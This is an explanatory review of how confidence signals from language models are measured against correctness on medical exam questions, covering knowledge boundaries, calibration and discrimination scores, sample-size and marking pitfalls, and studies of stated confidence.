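# Calibration and knowledge-boundary detection in language models answering medical questions

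## What it means to know the limits of one's knowledge

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it, and people now ask them medical questions at home and in hospitals. Clues that can help show whether a model's answer is right include the confidence it states when asked, the probabilities it computes while writing, the agreement among its repeated answers, and its internal activity. A number drawn from any of these is called a confidence signal. Researchers who study calibration test whether confidence signals match how often the model is right. Those who study knowledge boundaries examine which questions a model can answer from what it learned in training, and whether a confidence signal can identify them. Psychologists study people's ability to recognize the limits of their knowledge as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

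An exam question in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex while travelling. His urine contains white blood cells but a culture grows nothing, and he has no sores or rash. The options for the most likely cause are (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*, (B) lupus, (C) tuberculosis and (D) *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The right answer is chlamydia. Suppose a model picks syphilis and reports 95% confidence. A doctor who acted on this would give penicillin, which does not reliably clear chlamydia.

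A useful warning would have been a confidence score low enough to make the doctor stop, perhaps 40%, shown with this answer but not with the many answers the model gets right. It would have been even more useful for the doctor to learn that a sexually transmitted infection was likely, that the organism was uncertain, and that a chlamydia test would settle the question. A standing notice that the model can make mistakes does not help, because it also appears with the right answers.

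Current systems occasionally make confident errors. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", which choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. One of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave a probability of at least 90% to 979 of its answers, and 26 of those were wrong.

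### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes these hidden states through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every hidden state based on the tokens that came before, so the one for "negative" comes to reflect that a urine culture was negative in a young man with painful urination. The model then uses the final token's hidden state from the last layer to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

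Suppose that after the words "The answer is" the model gives 0.70 to "D", 0.22 to "A" and very little to the other letters. The token probability of its answer is then 0.70. For an answer several tokens long, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.73, so a long answer looks less probable than a short one even when the model is equally sure of every token. Different wordings of the same diagnosis also split the probability. More basically, these probabilities measure how likely a word is to come next, and it takes an experiment to find out how well they track whether the answer is true. Experiments are also needed to find out how well truth is tracked by hidden states, which researchers read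 with small trained classifiers called probes.

### The exam questions

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of multiple-choice questions. For MedQA, Jin and colleagues gathered real and practice questions for medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Each has four options, because the researchers deleted one wrong option at random to stay within fair-use law. The questions are long, averaging about 117 tokens, and many describe a patient before asking for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. Two doctors checked a sample of 100 questions and found enough evidence in 18 standard textbooks to answer 88 of them.

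*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collected 193,155 questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests for them. The questions cover 21 subjects and are short, averaging about 13 tokens, and many ask for a single fact. This matters for studying knowledge boundaries because a wrong answer on MedMCQA is more likely to mean that the model lacks the fact, while a wrong answer on MedQA can also come from misreading the case or making an error in reasoning about it.

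### The basic terms

The knowledge boundary is the line between questions a model can answer correctly from what it learned in training and questions it cannot. For instance, a model might name the usual cause of chlamydia-like symptoms but be unable to answer questions about a rare inherited kidney disorder.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models (2024)*, a survey, defines the limits of a model's knowledge formally. It represents a fact as the set of all question-answer pairs (q, a) that express it. The model passes on a pair if it assigns the right answer a probability P(a | q) above some threshold ε. If it passes on every wording tested, the fact counts as known whatever the prompt. If it passes on only some wordings, the model contains the fact, but whether it produces the fact depends on the prompt. If it fails on every possible wording, the model lacks a fact that people know.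 Facts that nobody knows form a separate category. Under this scheme, the boundary is much less sharp than the word suggests, and ignorance is hard to prove because an untried wording might still succeed.

Some definitions of the knowledge boundary include confidence. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) defines the questions inside the boundary as those a model can "confidently answer". This definition is awkward for testing whether confidence follows knowledge, because a model can be 95% sure that the answer is syphilis and be wrong.

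A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of every 100 diagnoses it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Freyer and colleagues report that two of their decision models, JEV and Solar Decide, both averaged about 98% probability on the answers they rated at 90% or more. JEV was right on 98.3% of those answers and Solar Decide on 89.2%. The same stated confidence therefore meant one error in 58 answers from JEV and one in nine from Solar Decide. Underconfidence also does harm because it makes a model hard to use, as Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*.

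Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model discriminates well if its mistaken diagnoses carry lower confidence than its correct ones. A model can be calibrated without discriminating. If it attached 85% to every diagnosis and was right 85% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help a doctor find the wrong diagnoses. A model that gave 99% to every correct diagnosis and 95% to every mistaken one would discriminate perfectly but be badly overconfident about its mistakes. Psychologists also call discrimination "resolution" or "metacognitive sensitivity". "Metacognitive accuracy" is a broader term that includes calibration, although *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) uses it for discrimination alone.

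Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the question on, because confidence is too low. For example, the model might refer the man with painful urination to a doctor instead of naming an organism. Abstaining can also withhold correct answers. In the MedQA counts for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a rule that held back every answer with confidence below 90% would have stopped 111 wrong answers and 181 right ones.

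Answerability is whether a question has a correct answer at all. Strike chlamydia from the man's list of options, and no remaining choice is right, however much medicine the model knows. The standard test sets barely touch this. Pal and colleagues removed questions with no best answer from MedMCQA, and Freyer and colleagues note that MedQA questions assume the information supplied is enough to choose, which a patient's record may not be. (A modified test called MetaMedQA exists to fill the gap.)

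### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question "Is this answer right?" is about a single answer, "Could the model answer this question?" is about both a model and a question, and "Does this question have an answer?" is about the question alone. Studies often use one number to answer all three, but a number that works well for one can be useless for another.

Blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, so a right answer does not prove knowledge. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models the same questions with and without the answer choices, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them. Much of that gap must consist of answers that the models could recognise, or reach by elimination, but could not produce unaided. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because some exam questions ask which of several statements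 is true and have no definite answer once the statements are removed.

A model can also answer wrongly when it knows the fact. It may fail to retrieve the fact under one wording, or the software may pick an unlikely token. The answer key can also be wrong. In the same study, all twelve models missed 107 of 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. When Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model audit the keys, it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. This evidence is only suggestive, because models trained on similar text can share a mistake and no panel of doctors has judged these questions. Still, some answers counted as confident errors are probably correct.

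Liu and colleagues list three reasons a clinical system may need to say "I don't know": the evidence conflicts, key facts about the patient are missing, or the question is outside the system's scope. The remedy depends on the reason. A stronger model might help with a question that is out of scope, but if a key fact is missing because a urine test was never done, the remedy is to do the test.

### Judging before answering and judging after

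The timing of a judgement also limits what it can assess. Before the model answers, a judgement can draw only on the question, so it can address whether the model is able to answer and whether an answer exists, but not whether a particular answer is correct. Suppose a model, asked about the man ten times, would give the correct answer, chlamydia, seven times and answer syphilis three times. The best possible estimate of success before answering is 70% for every attempt. Once the model has answered, a good estimate would be high for the seven chlamydia answers and low for the three syphilis answers.

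The early judgement still has practical advantages. A hospital could use it to send a question to a specialist before paying for an answer, and before a plausible mistake can sway anyone. The late judgement draws on more information, but in language models the answer is now part of the text from which the model predicts, so a model that has just written "syphilis" may continue with text that supports that answer. An experiment that compares a doctor's forecast of an exam score with a model's confidence in a finished answer is comparing an early judgement with a late one.

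### Exam scores and what they leave open

Current models do very well on licensing questions. In tests run in October 2026, Freyer and colleagues recorded 96.9% on MedQA for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the 28 configurations they tried. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that the medical AI company OpenEvidence had already reached 100% in September with its Darwin model. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, no longer takes new models because almost all recent ones score above 95%. For comparison, Nananukul and Kejriwal use a human expert score of 87%. On MedMCQA, which has proved harder, their best models scored 83.8%, against 90% for human experts.

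A clinician or patient cannot rely on a particular answer just because the model has a high accuracy score. A model that is right 95% of the time is still wrong on 5% of questions, and this average does not show which ones. Doctors also cannot safely assume that the errors fall on the questions they find hard. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) compared models with human candidates on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in the health professions. The best configuration scored 94.8%, but the correlation between question difficulty for people and for models was only 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty.

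Accuracy is also a poor guide to how reliable a model's confidence is. Among the decision models, Kev 4B had the lowest score on MedQA, 67.7%, and Solar Decide Flash did somewhat better with 72.9%. Yet of the answers each model gave with at least 90% confidence, Kev 4B got 3.0% wrong and Solar Decide Flash got 12.8% wrong. Kev 4B was that confident far less often, however, on 199 questions compared with 752 for Solar Decide Flash.

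Exam scores only partly predict how well a model performs in clinical practice. Kim and Yoon (2025) pooled 702 clinical evaluations of language models from 168 studies and found a correlation of 0.59 between scores on medical question sets and clinical performance, so a model can still do well on one and poorly on the other.

High scores make confidence harder to study. Measuring discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, requires wrong answers. GPT-6.1 Sol made 40 errors on the whole MedQA test set, and some of those may be due to faults in the questions. Darwin made none, so its discrimination can't be measured on MedQA. To get enough errors, researchers have to use weaker models or harder questions, or change familiar questions, for example by removing the answer options.

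## How confidence is scored against correctness

To score a model's confidence, researchers ask it a set of questions, record its confidence in each answer and mark the answer right or wrong. They then summarize the results as a single number, using one of several scores. Two common scores can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

Calibration scores require confidence expressed as a probability. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, point out that assessments of doctors often use phrases such as "somewhat confident", which can't show whether a doctor is overconfident. Discrimination scores only require a way to rank answers by confidence, so they also work for phrases, ratings out of five and raw numbers from inside a model.

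### Two models with the same accuracy

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary models to show how a calibration score can favour the less useful one. In a simplified version where both models are equally accurate, Model A and Model B each answer 100 medical questions and get 80 right. Model A reports 80% confidence every time, while Model B reports 95% on its 80 right answers and 60% on its 20 wrong ones.

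A doctor who noticed the pattern in Model B's confidence could find every mistake by checking only the answers marked 60%. With Model A, the doctor would have to check all 100 answers.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.16 | lower |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.074 | lower |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1.0 | higher |
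| Error rate among the 80 most confident answers | 20% on average | 0% | lower |

### Expected calibration error

ECE is the calibration score that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey of medical question answering. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each one:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

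Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, and accₖ and confₖ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall into two bins, and its ECE is 0.8 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.60| = 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16.

A doctor who took Model B's "60%" at face value would expect three in five of those answers to be right, but none are. Anyone with a record of Model B's past answers could fix most of this problem by relabelling 60% as "almost certainly wrong". Relabelling can't help Model A, because its right and wrong answers have the same confidence score.

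A model can also have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. *JUCAL* (2026) describes reducing ECE to zero by replacing every confidence with the model's average accuracy. When accuracy is high, ECE can be low even without this replacement. For example, a model that answers 97% of exam questions correctly and always reports 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.02.

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version tuned on medical material, on 1,552 questions from the Spanish residency exam. Medical tuning lowered ECE by 0.026, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, barely changed (+0.002, 95% interval −0.025 to +0.028). The tuned model was generally less confident and 2.3 percentage points less accurate. A hospital that looked only at ECE could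 wrongly conclude that the tuned model's confidence scores were better at identifying its mistakes.

ECE uses the absolute size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so a high value can mean overconfidence, underconfidence or a mix of both. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to choose between Alzheimer-type disease and depression as the cause of a patient's cognitive problems. The model's ECE was 0.151, and it was underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 78.4% and an accuracy of 93.5%.

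One remedy is to report average confidence minus accuracy as well, as *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) does. That study traced GPT-6 Luna's ECE of about 0.05 to underconfidence, while another model, Laya, averaged 72% confidence and was right on under 10% of questions. A signed average can still hide overconfidence on cases where a doctor might want a second opinion. In Nazzal's experiment, the model was underconfident overall, but when the evidence for moderate Alzheimer-type disease was mixed, it averaged 73% confidence and was right in only four of nine trials.

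### Bins and small samples

ECE also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins. With two equal-width bins, split at 50%, all of Model B's answers are in the upper one. Average confidence there is 88% and accuracy is 80%, so ECE drops from 0.16 to 0.08. This happens because Model B's underconfidence on right answers cancels part of its overconfidence on wrong ones when both are in the same bin. If the researcher instead ranks the answers by confidence and splits them into two groups of 50, ECE is 0.13.

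Narrow bins avoid this cancelling but leave fewer answers in each bin, so chance variation in accuracy looks like miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 80% confidence on each of 100 new questions. It will sometimes get 77 right and sometimes 84, and because ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error, the ECE will average about 0.03. If the confidences instead vary slightly around 80% and the researcher sorts the answers into ten bins of ten, the accuracy in each bin varies much more by chance. The average ECE then rises to about 0.10, though the true error is still zero.

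Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating models with known calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, since any deviation can only raise their measured error. In one simulation with evenly spread confidences, samples of under 500 reliably revealed miscalibration only if it was greater than 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples, while the whole MedQA test set has 1,273 questions.

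Studies of individual medical specialties use far fewer questions. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) uses 145 questions for each of six common specialties and between 106 and 372 for each of five less common ones. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.374 for a respiratory specialist agent and 0.380 for a gastroenterology specialist agent on 100 MedQA questions. Those errors are too large to be due to chance, but the difference of 0.006 between the two agents could easily be.

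Small samples can also favour uninformative confidence. A model that always reports the same confidence puts all its answers in one bin, so its score has little of this bias. The bias is larger for a model that varies its confidence from question to question, because its answers are spread over many bins. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves more generally that, under existing calibration measures, a forecaster can score at least as well by always reporting the base rate as by reporting what the evidence suggests.

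Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers, which gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins in all their tests. They also recommend either subtracting an estimate of the bias or using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. These changes help, but I would not expect any of them to make 100 questions enough for a fine comparison. A confidence interval at least shows how uncertain the result is. For Gemma-3-27B, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues report an ECE interval of 0.212 to 0.257 on 1,358 questions and 0.166 to 0.283 on 194.

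### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Model A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Model B scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074, so the Brier score puts the more useful model first.

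A model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is q and the model reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, unlike expected calibration error (ECE).

Averaging that expression over groups of answers with the same confidence, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, splits the Brier score into three terms:

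Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Here wₖ is the share of answers in group k, pₖ is their confidence, qₖ is their accuracy and ȳ is overall accuracy. The terms are:

- **Reliability**, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It measures much the same thing as ECE, and lower is better.
- **Resolution**, which measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall accuracy. Higher is better, so the formula subtracts it.
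- **Uncertainty**, which depends only on overall accuracy. It is largest when the model is right half the time.

Both imaginary models have an uncertainty of 0.16. Model A has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score is 0.16. Model B has a reliability of 0.074 and a resolution of 0.16, the highest possible at this accuracy, so its Brier score is 0.074. Changing each of Model B's two confidence levels to match its actual accuracy at that level would reduce both its reliability term and its Brier score to 0.

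The resolution term is narrower than what psychologists call "resolution" because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a perfectly reversed classifier gets the maximum resolution. A model that reported 0% on every right answer and 100% on every wrong one would have the same resolution as Model B, but its reliability term would be 1, the worst possible. The three terms add up only approximately when confidence varies within a bin. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the discrepancy for stated confidence was between 0.003 and 0.006, which could matter when two models' scores are close.

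Brier scores are hard to compare across models mainly because they depend so strongly on accuracy. On MedQA, Freyer and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.071 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 0.173 for Kev 4B. Luna was right on about 89% of questions and Kev on 68%, which gives uncertainty terms of 0.096 and 0.219. The difference in accuracy is enough to explain the whole gap in Brier scores. The evidence that Luna's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones is its AUROC, 0.895 against Kev's 0.784.

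Some studies use a different Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every option. Suppose that for the man with painful urination, a model gives 0.70 to syphilis, 0.22 to chlamydia (the correct answer) and 0.04 to each of the other two options. Scoring only the chosen answer gives 0.70² = 0.49, while scoring all four options gives about 1.10. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues use the multi-option version, so their 0.472 for Gemma-3-27B on the older exams does not mean its confidence was several times worse than Luna's.

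### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with half credit for a tie. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it as

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

where C⁺ is the confidence in the right answer and C⁻ the confidence in the wrong one. Each imaginary model has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. Every pair is a tie for Model A, so it scores 0.5, the same as random numbers would. Model B gets every pair in the right order and scores 1.0.

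AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, a researcher gradually lowers the confidence needed to accept an answer and plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. Doctors may know the measure from diagnostic tests, where it describes how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones. Here it describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

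AUROC depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers, so it does not detect overconfidence. Testoni and Calixto asked ten models each clinical question ten times and used the spread of the answers as a confidence signal. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best AUROC but some of the worst calibration. It also had the best AUROC in obstetrics and gynaecology, where it answered only about half the questions correctly.

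A low AUROC is harder to repair than a high ECE. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, preserves the ranking of a given set of answer confidences, so it leaves their AUROC unchanged. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.506 on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level medical questions. Five correction methods failed because the confidence scores barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

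An AUROC above 0.5 can also come from a small minority of answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave the maximum confidence to 87% to 97% of their answers but still scored between 0.527 and 0.683, entirely because of the remaining answers. A hospital could do little with a confidence score that is the same for almost every patient.

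*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) points out that AUROC depends partly on how hard the questions are for the model, so two models can have different AUROCs without differing in self-knowledge. Psychologists developed meta-d′ and the M-ratio to account for this.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how often accepted answers would be wrong if people used a model's confidence to decide which ones to accept. Researchers rank the answers from most to least confident and accept them one at a time. Coverage is the share of all answers accepted so far, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

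Model B has zero risk up to 80% coverage. Every answer added after that is wrong, so risk rises to 11% at 90% coverage and 20% at full coverage. Model A's answers all have the same confidence, so a threshold can only accept all of them or none. Some software breaks such ties by file order and draws a curve anyway. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) identifies this as a source of random noise. These ties matter for stated confidence, because many answers often share the same round number.

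The curve, like the Brier score, depends on both accuracy and discrimination. Cacioli tested four models on general-knowledge questions and kept the half of the answers with the highest token probabilities. Llama-3-Base's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma-2's rose from 62.7% to 80.1%. Someone choosing a model to answer only half the questions would still prefer Gemma-2, although selecting answers by confidence improved Llama-3-Base's accuracy more.

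Researchers often average the risk over all levels of coverage, which gives the area under the curve. For Model B this is about 0.02, and for Model A with ties broken at random it is about 0.20. But the average gives enormous weight to the top of the ranking. If the single most confident answer out of 100 is wrong, that one mistake adds about 0.05 to the area, more than all 20 of Model B's mistakes together. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes counting accepted errors as a share of all questions instead, which gives an area of

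(1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

where acc is accuracy. Model A scores 0.10 and Model B scores 0.02. The formula makes the contributions of discrimination and accuracy explicit.

Neither area shows how many answers a clinic should hold back, since that depends on the cost of a mistake. The Spanish residency exam gives three points for a right answer and takes away one for a wrong one, so it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%. Three of the four models that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested had an AUROC of about 0.80, yet abstaining never improved their scores. Even the least confident tenth of their answers was right more than 35% of the time. In a clinic, a wrong treatment can do far more harm than a third of the good that a right one does. (Certainty-based marking, an exam method for students, raises the penalty for confident errors.)

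### When a model makes few mistakes

AUROC is in effect the average, over all wrong answers, of the share of right answers ranked above each one by confidence. If a model gets 95 of 100 cardiology questions right, each of the five wrong answers makes up a fifth of that average. Moving one of them from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 0.2, which is about the difference between a mediocre signal and an excellent one.

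Nazzal's AUROC of 0.876 is based on only seven errors in 108 trials. Each case was used three times with different prompts, so the errors come from at most five different cases. The rheumatology study gives no AUROC for models with fewer than five errors, which excluded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on its Spanish exam questions, but five errors are still very few for estimating an AUROC. With roughly 45 errors on the 2025 exam, Gemma-3-27B had an AUROC of 0.854 (interval 0.790 to 0.910).

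Faulty answer keys also distort AUROC. Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit suggested that many questions missed by every model had faulty keys. If the key is wrong for two of a model's five supposed errors, the model may be right to be confident in both answers, but that confidence will lower its AUROC.

### When the marking is wrong

All these scores assume that each answer is marked correctly. Marking multiple-choice answers mostly means reading off a letter, but written answers are harder. If the reference answer is "*Chlamydia trachomatis*" and the model writes, "The most likely cause is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, given the recent unprotected sex and the negative culture," a program that requires an exact match will mark the answer wrong.

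Suppose the program marks ten of Model B's 80 right answers wrong. Model B's answers and confidence haven't changed, but its measured accuracy falls to 70%. The ten answers now count as errors made at 95% confidence, so ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.18, the Brier score rises from 0.074 to 0.164, and AUROC drops from 1.0 to 0.83. At 80% coverage, the measured risk is 12.5% instead of zero.

Cacioli found a fault of this kind in earlier versions of the general-knowledge study. The marking program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, largely because it did not recognize the right term inside a longer sentence. The corrected program accepted any answer containing the term. Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points, and its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, which moved it from first to third of the four models. The corrected results no longer supported an earlier finding that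 less accurate models had more informative confidence.

Accepting any answer that contains the right term lets some wrong answers pass. If the right term is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, this method would accept "*Chlamydia trachomatis* is unlikely, and syphilis fits better," or a list of every plausible organism. Word-overlap measures can also favor wrong answers. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a question about the genes behind hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a bone disorder. A model that named the wrong gene got a higher overlap score than one that named the two correct genes, because its answer shared more generic phrasing with the reference answer.

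Marking errors distort an evaluation most when they are related to confidence. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that random marking errors make AUROC noisier and can pull it towards 0.5, but do not favour one confidence signal over another. Answer length, however, can affect both confidence and marks. Long answers have lower probabilities, and many overlap measures also give them lower marks, so the two agree for reasons unrelated to correctness. Answer length alone, used as a confidence signal, did about as well as purpose-built methods under overlap-based marking, but came last when another language model did the marking.

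Language-model judges also agreed best with human markers in that study, which checked 450 answers by hand. They are probably the best option for large sets of written answers, if doctors check a sample. However, if the same model supplies the confidence and marks the answer, the same error could lead it to give a wrong answer high confidence and mark it "correct".

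## Confidence taken from a model's answers

A hospital that uses a commercial language model usually sees only the text the model writes, but it can get two confidence signals from that text. It can ask the model how confident it is (stated confidence), or ask the same question several times and count the matching answers (answer agreement). Token probability, which the model computes as it writes, is available only if the supplier releases it.

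### Stated confidence

The quickest way to get a stated confidence is to ask for it along with the answer. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) prompted nine models to reply with only a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. For the man with painful urination, a model might reply "D" and "95". A program extracts the 95 and treats it as a 95% probability that D is right. This method adds a few words to the output and works with any chatbot.

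The model writes "95" by predicting tokens, as it writes everything else. Nothing in this process ties the number to the probability the model gave "D" a moment earlier, so the two can differ widely.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) first asked the model for an explanation and an answer letter, then sent the question and answer back in a second message for a rating. Their wording was confusing because it asked the model to rate the answer's "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant "definitely certain". In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked for a percentage for each option, totaling 100, which also shows the model's second choice.

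Omar and colleagues took 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, for a total of 1,965. The newest of the 12 models they tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. On average, the models gave 76.1% confidence when right and 74.4% when wrong. Weaker models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B was right on 46% of questions and averaged 76% confidence, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 74% and averaged 70%.

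Qwen2-72B's confidence was nearly useless for finding its mistakes, averaging 58.6% on right answers and 56.5% on wrong ones. Yet the model looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, with an average confidence of 57.7% and an accuracy of 57.8%. GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps in confidence between right and wrong answers, at 5.4 points. If its confidence scores followed a bell curve, that gap would give an AUROC of about 0.60, meaning a wrong answer would have higher confidence than a right one in about four out of ten pairs.

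Boie and colleagues tested newer models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second of the six models for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. The models' average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where they were also least accurate. The researchers did not control for question difficulty, so harder questions may explain some of that difference.

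Each model's ECE in a specialty comes from only 100 questions, so chance alone can add several hundredths. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o is probably real, but the gap of 0.003 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could easily be noise. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model can flag its errors.

ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A model that was always right and always reported 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions, as Boie and colleagues say it does.

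Stated confidence can also stay the same while accuracy changes a great deal. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, data on 300 hospital admissions and asked it to predict acute kidney injury. They tried four versions of the prompt:

| Added to the patient's data | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.0% | 0.856 |
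| The five features a separate statistical model relied on most | 52.0% | 0.856 |
| Four solved examples | 68.3% | 0.937 |
| Both | 75.3% | 0.939 |

With nothing added to the prompt, the model identified no cases of kidney injury, yet its average confidence was 86%. Adding the five features to the solved examples raised accuracy by seven points and left confidence almost unchanged. Dasula and colleagues conclude that stated confidence carries no information about correctness on this kind of data. That conclusion is strong for a test of one small model on one prediction task. Still, a hospital that has chosen a confidence threshold for one prompt should recheck it whenever the prompt changes.

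Models also state high confidence when they make serious errors in material written for patients. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models stated high confidence in 88.4% of their worst errors. The share was 100% for Grok, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some newer models still have this problem. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked models to diagnose skin conditions from patients' photographs and rate their confidence out of five. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave the top rating, it agreed with dermatologists 67% of the time. Its confidence was almost unrelated to that of three dermatologists who judged the same cases (correlation 0.08), and the correlation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only slightly higher (0.18). A clinic that sent a dermatologist only the cases where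 the model had low confidence would miss many that dermatologists find uncertain.

The best evidence for stated confidence comes from GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model tested in September and October 2026. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave it 915 difficult diagnostic cases from published case reports and asked for a probability for each option. It was right on 82.4% of the cases, and its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77. For 71% of its answers, it stated a probability of at least 90%. Of those answers, 91% were right, so a doctor who accepted them all would still act on a wrong diagnosis in about one case in 11.

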